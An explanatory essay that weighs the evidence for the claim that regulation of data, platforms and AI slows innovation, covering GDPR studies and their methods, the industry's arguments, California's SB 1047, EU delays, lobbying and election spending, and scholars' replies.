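# Does regulation slow innovation in AI and digital platforms? The industry's arguments and the evidence

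## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Technology companies often argue that new rules on personal data, online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) will slow innovation. The dispute is sharpest in Europe. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, describe two camps. Critics hold that the European Union's rules create costs for firms, especially small ones, that outweigh the new opportunities, and that Europe is falling behind in building firms that can compete globally. The European Commission has long replied that common standards, a single market and public trust help new technology to spread. Meyers and de Streel side with neither camp and argue that the effect depends on what a rule targets and how well lawmakers design it. Their paper was published by CERRE, a think tank. Its members Amazon, Microsoft and Booking.com, along with several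 regulators, gave the project support or input.

Regulation here means rules that set minimum standards for products or directly govern how firms behave in a market. Taxes, subsidies and bankruptcy law affect innovation too, but they raise separate questions.

### The laws

Most of the evidence on digital rules concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data. It must state the purpose in advance and let people see, correct and delete the data it holds about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in effect since 2020, gives Californians the right to see and delete their data and to stop companies from selling it.

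Two other EU laws deal with online platforms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for the largest platforms, including a ban on ranking their own services above their rivals'. The Digital Services Act covers illegal content and requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the wider risks they create.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and separate duties for general-purpose models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The law requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

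### How a rule could slow or speed innovation

Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review of the economic research, list the ways in which that law might matter. Four of them do harm:

- Firms have less data to work with. They may not freely reuse data for a new purpose, and anonymising data can strip out the information that made it useful.
- Investors may avoid technologies or business models that they think the law disfavours. Young companies depend on outside capital, and also on the advice and contacts that come with it.
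- Compliance costs, the money and staff time that go into meeting a rule, use up resources. A firm can protect its innovation budget and cut elsewhere, but not if the extra risk assessments and contracts fall on the innovation project itself.
- Competition tilts towards large, older firms, which have lawyers, established customers and their own stores of data. That reduces innovation to the extent that new firms produce more of it.

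Regulation can also help innovation in three ways. Firms that must comply create a market for technology that makes compliance easier. People who trust the law to protect them may be more willing to try an unfamiliar product. The right to move one's data between providers could strengthen competition.

Other kinds of laws can delay or redirect innovation. A company that is unsure what a rule requires may hold a product back until it finds out. Rules that require a regulator to approve products before sale, as with medicines, deliberately delay their release. A rule that blocks one technology may lead inventors to work on another.

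Evidence that one of these mechanisms operates does not by itself show that innovation has slowed. If venture capital falls, innovation has probably become harder, but the same number of new products may still appear. Martin and von Grafenstein would consider the evidence strong if both the conditions for innovation and innovation itself had worsened, and if researchers could trace both changes to the GDPR. Few of the papers they reviewed measure innovation itself.

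### Four claims in one

The definition of innovation is partly a matter of convention. The OECD's *Oslo Manual* (2018), a guide for statistical surveys, defines a business innovation as a new or improved product or process that differs significantly from the firm's earlier ones and that the firm has put on the market or into use. A firm that adopts someone else's invention is therefore innovating. The manual describes "significantly" as subjective, since the same improvement to an online service may be trivial for a large research-heavy company but significant for a small one. An innovation also does not have to benefit anyone, and even a product that causes health or safety problems qualifies. A fall in innovation under this definition is therefore not necessarily a loss to society.

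"Regulation slows innovation" can mean at least four things, and a study that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

The claim can mean that regulation reduces the total amount of innovation. To show this, a researcher has to count innovations of every kind, everywhere the rule might have an effect, and compare that count with an estimate of what it would have been without the rule.

The claim can also mean that regulation changes the kind of innovation firms pursue. Engineers who would have built a new service may spend the year reworking an old one to comply with the law, and the reworked service may also count as an innovation. A total would not show this change, so the data have to separate, for instance, radical innovations (products new to the market) from incremental ones (products new only to the firm, or improved versions of old ones). Lawmakers may have wanted the change,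 and Meyers and de Streel note that regulation can steer innovation towards uses of greater social value.

Regulation may instead move innovation elsewhere. A start-up founded in Boston instead of Berlin is a loss to Germany but not obviously to the world. Testing for this requires figures from both places, preferably ones that follow particular investors or firms across the border. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did this for the GDPR by comparing deals in European start-ups led by American investors with those led by European investors, and found that the American investors pulled back more.

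Finally, regulation may delay innovation. Testing this requires launch dates for the same product in several countries, over a period long enough to distinguish delayed launches from those that never happen. In a study that covers only twelve months, a product launched in the fourteenth month will look like one that the rule prevented.

On its own, a fall in European venture deals is equally consistent with fewer start-ups worldwide and with the same number worldwide but more of them outside Europe.

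### What the usual measures miss

Nobody keeps a complete register of innovations, so researchers use stand-ins such as patents. Patents are public, dated and sorted by technology, which makes them useful for detecting changes in the direction of innovation. But a patented invention may never become a product that people use, and much software is never patented. A firm that adopts existing technology has nothing to patent, though the OECD counts this as innovation. The total number of patents can also stay flat while the mix changes. Martin and von Grafenstein review one study in which this happened after the GDPR, as patents on compliance technology rose.

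Spending on research and development (R&D) measures the resources put into innovation, not the results. A burdensome rule can even increase this spending if a company counts redesigning a product for compliance as R&D.

Data on venture deals come from commercial databases such as Crunchbase and VentureXpert, which list each funding round's date and size, the start-up's industry and location, and the location of its investors. Economists can use these data to track monthly investment in the United States and Europe. But a deal shows only that investors expect future innovation, which may not happen. The databases also omit what established companies develop with their own revenue, a serious gap in an industry where a few very large firms do much of the development.

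Counts of new products come closest to the OECD's definition, though they can change for reasons unrelated to any law. A widely cited study of Google's app store attributed a mass disappearance of apps around 2018 to the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein report the objections that Google was purging low-quality apps at the time and that Apple's store had no comparable loss. A simple count also gives a trivial app the same weight as a major one. Launch dates measure delay, but only for products that a firm launched somewhere, so they miss ideas that managers dropped at the planning stage.

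Surveys can capture those dropped ideas by asking firms about projects they postponed or abandoned. The answers depend on managers' judgement of what caused what, and those managers may have reasons to dislike the rule. The answers also seldom show the size of the effect, since a firm that gave up a minor project and one that gave up its most promising project tick the same box. Surveys can also miss the firms that critics of regulation worry about most, such as five-person start-ups. BELSPO's *CIS 2018 main results*, the Belgian science-policy office's report on a standard European innovation survey, describes a sample that excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees, omits some sectors and had a response rate of about 57%.

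*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) describes a measurement problem specific to privacy law. Visitors who refuse consent can disappear from a website's records even though they still visit. A fall in recorded traffic after May 2018 therefore reflects both lost visitors and visitors who were no longer recorded.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Whatever the measure, a before-and-after comparison is not enough, because venture deals and patents rise and fall for many reasons. Most studies of the GDPR therefore use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a regulated group with the change over the same period in an unregulated one, the control group. Take some invented numbers for venture deals before and after a new EU law:

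| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| United States | 100 | 115 | +15 |
| Difference (EU minus US) | | | −25 |

Europe has 10 fewer deals than before the law, but the law's estimated effect is a loss of 25. The estimate includes another 15 deals that Europe would supposedly have gained without the law, judging by what happened in America.

The comparison relies on the strong assumption that, without the law, outcomes in Europe and the comparison region would have changed by the same amount. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) call this parallel trends in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* Nobody can observe Europe without the law, so researchers usually check whether the two regions moved together before it. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have too little statistical power to detect a divergence, so passing one proves little.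 The regions can also diverge later for reasons unrelated to the law. Johnson points out that any large economic shock specific to the EU after May 2018 would bias many GDPR studies. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that a divergence could also come from the American side, where investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe.

The method also assumes that nobody reacts before the law takes effect. If investors had already started to avoid European start-ups, so that the EU's starting figure of 100 would otherwise have been 105, the estimate of 25 leaves out five deals that the law prevented. The GDPR has two plausible starting points, its adoption in 2016 and its application in 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found much weaker effects on venture investment after adoption than after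 application. Early reactions are also hard to identify from the data, because a gap that opens before a rule begins may come from anticipation, from trends that were never parallel, or from both (*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, 2026).

For the claim that innovation moves elsewhere, the most troublesome assumption is that the law does not affect the control group. Suppose that 5 of the 115 American deals are ones that investors diverted from Europe because of the law. The control group then "no longer identifies the counterfactual trend", as Butts (2021) puts it in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*. Without the law, America would have had 110 deals and, assuming parallel trends, so would Europe. Europe has therefore lost 20 deals, not the 25 suggested by comparing it with America. The two regions together have 205 deals instead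 of 220, a total loss of 15.

Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove the general result that when effects can spill over, the method yields the effect on the regulated group minus the effect on the control group, here −20 − 5 = −25. It cannot separate the two effects without further assumptions.

The estimate can also understate the loss. Global firms sometimes adopt EU rules everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect, and American start-ups might lose deals because of it. If they lost 5, both regions would have reached 120 without the law. Europe would then have lost 30 deals and the two regions together 35, but the table would look the same. An estimate of −25 is therefore compatible with a combined loss of 15, 25 or 35 deals, depending on how the law affected the United States, which the comparison assumes was unaffected.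 Johnson considers this a real concern for studies of venture investment because capital moves freely between countries.

Where no single country makes a good comparison, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of unregulated countries that matches the regulated one before the rule began. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, illustrates the method with the effect of German reunification in 1990 on incomes in West Germany. The best match was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. This mix had almost the same average income per head in the 1980s as West Germany, while a simple average of 16 wealthy countries was much lower. The gap that opens after 1990 is the estimated effect. To judge whether the gap could be chance, researchers run placebo tests, in which they repeat the exercise for each of the other countries as if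 it had reunified and check whether West Germany's gap stands out. With 16 comparison countries, even the most extreme result has a 1 in 17 probability of arising by luck, which limits how certain the conclusion can be. Small effects are also hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Reunification may also have hurt Austria, which has the largest weight, and such a spillover would make the method understate the harm to West Germany.

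Both methods measure the effect of a law as firms followed it and regulators enforced it at the time, not the effect of the law as written. In surveys that Johnson cites, most firms admitted that they did not yet comply with the GDPR when it began to apply. Regulators imposed no fines on the online advertising industry over its tracking until the end of 2020. Estimates from those early years therefore reflect a period when many firms only partly complied, and stricter enforcement might have produced larger effects.

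## The arguments technology firms make against regulation

Few technology companies say they oppose all regulation. They usually object to a particular bill, or to the level of government proposing it, and give slower innovation as one reason among several. Six arguments recur in their letters and testimony, and each rests on assumptions that may not hold for a given law.

### Compliance costs and small firms

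The simplest argument is that money spent on compliance cannot go to research. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, made this case in a letter to Congress published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025). Citing a study for the European Commission, it estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost over $200,000 at the start and nearly $80,000 a year afterwards. A start-up at the earliest funding stage has about $50,000 a month to spend, so the initial cost equals four months of its budget. A think tank's higher estimate, nearly half a million dollars, equals almost ten months. Both estimates date from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the law, and the most expensive duties apply only to products in the Act's high-risk category.

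The argument that compliance costs slow innovation holds only if firms take the money from research and the law requires work they would not have done anyway. A developer that already tests its models for safety pays little extra when a law requires those tests.

The second argument is that regulation hurts small firms most. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote in a letter opposing California's SB 1047 that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while start-ups have to hire expensive outside counsel. Engine made a similar argument about privacy law, saying that start-ups spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on compliance, plus another $15,000 to $60,000 each time a state adds or amends a law.

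The argument that regulation favours large companies holds only if compliance costs are largely fixed, so that a firm of ten people pays nearly as much as one of ten thousand, and if the law applies to small firms at all. Lawmakers often exempt small firms, which is why disputes over AI bills are so often about where to set the thresholds. The largest companies may still oppose a rule that gives them this advantage, because they can lose more from the rule itself than they gain from weaker rivals.

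### Limits on data

The third argument is that AI developers need large amounts of data and that privacy law keeps it from them. *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro, 2018) made this case two months before the GDPR began to apply. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies, published the paper.

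"The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI" objected mainly to the rule against reusing personal data for a new purpose, which it expected to stop firms from experimenting. It also objected to the right to have a human review automated decisions with serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Firms use AI to avoid paying people to do such work, the paper argued, so having to pay them anyway removes much of the reason to adopt it. It also argued that a duty to explain decisions would push firms towards simpler and less accurate algorithms, and that deleting people's data on request could damage systems that had learned from it. Of the nine provisions the paper examined, it found that only the right to move data between providers might help AI. It forecast that unless the EU amended the law, it would "all but consign Europe to second-tier status" in the AI economy.

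The argument holds only if the products need personal data, and Wallace and Castro acknowledged that a substantial number of AI uses do not. It also requires that firms cannot get similar results from anonymised data or with people's consent, and that the law hurts European firms more than their foreign rivals. The law binds both when they handle Europeans' data, but Wallace and Castro replied that European firms depend more on that data.

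Their forecast is hard to test because they named neither a measure nor a date. Europe trails the United States in AI, but it also did before 2018. One of their technical premises is out of date. They wrote that systems which learn without human labelling must keep all their training data to preserve the rules they derived from it. Today's large language models store what they have learned as numerical weights and run without the original data, though removing one person's information from those weights is difficult.

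### Differing state laws and foreign rivals

In May 2025, while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, more than 30 start-up founders wrote in support of it. They counted over 600 AI bills before state legislatures that year and warned that an inconsistent "50-state patchwork" would break companies like theirs. The Arizona Technology Council wrote that small and medium-sized businesses might lack the resources to deal with conflicting requirements.

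State laws in force would seriously slow innovation only if they differed so much that one version of a product could not satisfy them all at a reasonable cost. The number of bills is weak evidence of that, since a bill is only a proposal. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which opposed the moratorium, told the same committee that the laws states had passed showed "a surprising commonality". The argument also supports a single national law as much as having none. The founders wanted the moratorium first and hoped that Congress would then quickly agree on national standards.

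Companies often combine arguments against regulation with a warning about China. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese developers were "rapidly catching up", so it was the worst time to introduce unproven burdens. In its own letter on SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) instead argued that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its lead over China.

The argument that regulation would let China overtake the United States in AI holds only if three things are true: the American lead is small enough that a delay would forfeit it, the rule causes a delay of that size, and Chinese developers do not face comparable constraints. Companies invoke China against both a duty to publish a safety plan and a duty to obtain a licence before every release, though the two would cause very different delays.

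### Early rules and existing law

The last argument is that rules written early fit the technology badly, and that new rules are unnecessary because existing law covers the harms. Andreessen Horowitz recalled American export controls from the 1990s on "supercomputers", whose limits today's smartphones would exceed. The firm expected any AI law that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them to become outdated in the same way, since that power was growing about fourfold a year. As for existing law, it is already a crime to build a biological weapon or launch a large cyberattack, with or without AI.

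The objection that rules go out of date fails if the law lets a regulator update its thresholds. SB 1047 allowed this, and Andreessen Horowitz objected that the regulator would have too much discretion. The two objections conflict, because giving officials the freedom to keep a rule up to date also makes the rule less predictable.

The second part holds only if it is enough to punish the person who misuses a model, without imposing any duty on the company that built it. Andreessen Horowitz argued in the same letter that developers' liability under existing law is limited and that SB 1047 would significantly expand it. That suggests existing law left a gap, at least for developers, though it does not show that the bill was the right way to fill it.

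### California's SB 1047

All of these arguments, except the one about data, came up in the fight over SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Developers of these models would have had to test for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut a model down if it posed a significant threat, according to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. They would also have had to write a safety protocol, review it every year, secure the model against intruders and hire an outside auditor. In the version that Andreessen Horowitz attacked on 2 August, the penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

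Andreessen Horowitz objected most strongly to the bill's requirement that developers describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury. The firm argued that executives would have to guess at remote dangers and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable one, making the documents useless. It also claimed that the bill would cover start-ups, writing that their training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million. As evidence, it noted that many had raised more than that from investors, but this is weaker support because a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on training one model.

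Andreessen Horowitz also warned in the letter that at least three existing models exceeded one of the bill's computing thresholds. But according to the passage it quoted, that threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, whereas the firm counted the power used for each model's whole training. The firm had a stronger case when it pointed out that the bill set no minimum for some modified copies of covered models, so a small company adapting a large open model might have had duties under the bill.

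Meta, which lets others download and modify many of its models, argued that a developer cannot control what people do with a model after downloading it. It said that making developers liable for those people's actions would discourage companies from releasing models openly.

In mid-August legislators amended the bill to remove the perjury penalty and the proposed new regulator, and to exempt developers who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing in its letter of 21 August that risks such as biological weapons were a matter for federal agencies, and that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

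Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That was largely fair, since the company's complaint was about which government should make the rules. Whether firms would have left California depended on the bill's reach, because leaving would help a developer only if the law stopped at the state border. Wiener maintained that the bill would also bind developers elsewhere, which Andreessen Horowitz disputed.

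The bill had prominent supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by the senator's office, listed endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. Wiener responded to concerns about cost by saying that the bill asked laboratories only to carry out safety evaluations they had already publicly promised. If so, it would have added little expense for companies that kept those promises.

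The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He accepted the need for safeguards but objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also warned that it might curb beneficial innovation. Because SB 1047 never became law, the predictions about its effects cannot be checked, though California's milder SB 53 now offers a partial test.

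### The European "stop the clock" letters

The industry's largest recent campaign in Europe sought to delay regulation rather than repeal it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies published an open letter asking the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They included the heads of the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, as well as those of Airbus and Lufthansa, which mainly use AI that others develop. The signatories argued that EU rules had become unclear and overlapping and that companies needed time to comply. Groups of start-ups, investors and technology lobbyists made similar appeals that summer.

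The Act's technical standards, which would tell firms in detail how to comply, were behind schedule, so a firm could face a legal duty before it knew how to meet it. The companies' complaint about this did not depend on any forecast about innovation. A pause makes sense if the standards arrive during it. Otherwise it only prolongs the uncertainty and penalises firms that had prepared on time.

The European Commission at first refused to delay the AI Act, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The EU adopted the delay in 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. Meta had declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it.

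### Lobbying and election spending

Companies have spent increasing amounts promoting these arguments. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, reported about $24 million for 2024. In October 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual budget for lobbying in Brussels at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023.

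In the United States, the industry also spends on elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and its other main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network favours light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company has given millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections, according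 to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The two networks opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, and found that the race accounted for over two-fifths of the networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

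AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The close November contest on which they spent the most was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending there at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

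These results are a poor measure of what voters think about AI regulation. Democrats also won Senate races in Ohio and Texas, where *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) lists cryptocurrency money but no AI money, so a general swing against Republicans probably explains much of the outcome. High win rates would also have been weak evidence of voters' views. Leading the Future followed the model of the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

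### A divided industry

By mid-2026 several companies that had warned against regulation were asking for it, partly because they had found that the government could restrict them even without an AI law. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes the change. In June the Trump administration put export controls on two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of another to about 20 approved partners. Executives told Politico that these improvised controls did more damage than anything the previous administration had proposed. A trade association representing leading AI companies called for "a formal process". Uncertainty, usually an argument against regulation, had become an argument for legislation, because with a written rule companies would at least know what they had to do before a launch.

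Some people in the industry also fear the technology. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted to make sure that governments and companies could slow development later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request still conflicts with the assumption behind most of the industry's arguments, that faster development is better.

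By September, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman were seeking more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). President Donald Trump led the opposition. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he considered the industry already regulated.

American officials made the same argument abroad. At a G20 meeting around the start of September, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios promoted the "Carolina Principles", under which governments would apply existing law first and write new rules only for genuinely new situations. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reports that Musk criticised European regulation at the meeting for harming technological progress. Two weeks later, his name appeared among those seeking oversight in Washington.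 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, urged the G20 governments to establish safety testing. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, has joined other companies in warning against premature restrictions on models. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft, by contrast, raised safety concerns alongside OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

### Anthropic's draft bill

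Agreement that there should be rules did not settle what they should contain. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have outside evaluators check the leading laboratories' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting for the models it covers.

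Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators and override similar state laws. But Anthropic's draft has no licensing or standards for the evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that, under the draft, a court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under present law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the company's business interests had influenced the draft. This is a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which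 rules come to serve the firms they govern. He still preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the draft's contents "sensible policies". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the bill did not include everything the company wanted and promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that such changes would not fix the central problem, because a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. Hashim objected that the draft was too rigid, much as the industry warns about early rules. Hashim argued that the Commerce Department could never set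 standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could strengthen the law as the technology changed.

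## How ethics and social-science researchers answer

Scholars in ethics, law and the social sciences often respond to the industry's claim that regulation slows innovation without estimating the size of any slowdown. Some ask who gains from the claim, some deny that more innovation is always better, and some argue that a race between countries is a poor reason to drop safety rules.

### Whose interests the claim serves

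Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, treat "regulation stifles innovation" as a story that helps companies capture regulation. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

- Direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations.
- Conflicting involvement, as when officials take jobs with companies they used to regulate, or own shares in them.
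- Market influence, such as recruiting small firms to oppose a rule.
- Elusion of law, which includes ignoring laws, misreading them and retaliating against whistleblowers.
- Influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research, exaggerating what a technology can do and playing down its harms.

The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI policy from around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two researchers independently read each article, noted the mechanisms and any arguments used to justify them, and settled their differences by discussion.

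They recorded 249 instances of capture. Justifying arguments appeared in 49 articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all articles, just one article more than complaints about red tape (15%). Appeals to the national interest ranked third and competitiveness fourth.

These percentages depend heavily on who chose the articles. The innovation argument appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 13% of the Reuters ones, while lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The Reuters figures are the better guide, though they reflect what journalists print as well as what companies say. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage in which technology companies supplied 67% of the quotes and civil society groups 6%. Classifying the articles also required much judgement. Before discussing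 their choices, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

The study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes laws, as its authors acknowledge. It also does not test whether the companies are right. Under its scheme, a company that complains about unfair rules counts as "playing victim" even if the rules really are unfair.

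The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, describes how governments came to treat regulation as a barrier. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later the company opposed California's AI bill, SB 1047. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned Governor Newsom that the bill could hurt the state's "innovation economy". In January 2025 President Trump ordered the repeal of federal policies that he considered barriers to AI innovation, and the next month the European Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for AI.

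AI Now argues that companies backed regulation only while governments favoured it. That fits 2025 better than 2026, when Altman and other chief executives asked for more oversight against the president's wishes. The companies' earlier turn against regulation was also less complete than it looks, because OpenAI still wanted federal rules.

One reply to both accounts is that a motive does not make a claim false. A company that will have to pay for a rule has reason to exaggerate the cost, but it also knows more about that cost than anyone else. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a similar problem with information about harms. Developers may understand the dangers of their products better than the government does, but officials struggle to get the truth from them because they hope to profit from those products. It is more sensible to check companies' statements against independent figures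 than to assume they are false.

Companies may also want regulation for selfish reasons. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often seek rules because rules can keep competitors out. His examples included the American aviation regulator, which had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Callander expects something similar in AI. The first companies to succeed may lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach, and newer firms will then copy that approach instead of trying a different one.

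If Stigler was right, a company's support for a rule is no better a guide to the rule's merit than its opposition would be. The theory also partly supports the industry's claim, because rules that established firms helped write could well slow innovation.

### What innovation is for

Some innovations do harm, so less innovation is not always a loss. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, goes further and disputes that privacy and innovation conflict at all. In *What Privacy Is For* (2013), she calls the view that privacy is anti-innovation "a non sequitur". That view is older than the GDPR. In 2010 Representative Marsha Blackburn told a Senate subcommittee that under European privacy rules "innovation stalls".

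Cohen argues that new ideas come from play and experiment, which require some privacy. People who expect to be watched are less likely to try things that might fail or look strange. Companies that track people and continually adjust what they see also steer them towards predictable tastes. Less privacy therefore means fewer original ideas. In *The Surveillance-Innovation Complex* (2014), Cohen adds that both privacy and innovation are constructs, and that how a society relates them will shape what its regulators do.

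Calo (2011), in *Privacy & Innovation*, cites studies in which people were less creative when they felt observed. Calo also concedes that excessive privacy claims can kill good ideas. Some people believe that Steamtunnels, a website that Stanford University shut down over privacy and copyright concerns, would otherwise have become a social network in 1999.

Cohen's argument is about the public's creativity, while the industry's is about what firms produce. Both could be right about the same law, which might give people more freedom to experiment and also deprive a company of data it needs. A law might also fail to provide the kind of privacy Cohen has in mind. If it relies on consent notices, for example, people who click through them are watched as closely as before. Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, writes that the "privacy-versus-innovation" argument at first seems absurd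 or even manipulative, but he thinks it deserves a closer look.

Responsible innovation is a school of thought concerned with who decides which technologies to develop. Its best-known statement is *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. They ask researchers to anticipate the effects of their work, examine their own assumptions, involve the public and change course in response.

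Their main example is a British project on cooling the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The project team planned to test a balloon and hose one kilometre up. A review panel asked for more public consultation first, and the team later cancelled the test, partly because of a conflict of interest over a patent application. Public funders paid for the project, so they could insist on a review. A private AI company has no such funder and can ignore the framework unless a law requires it.

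The harms of a technology are also hard to anticipate. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that are easy to alter later.

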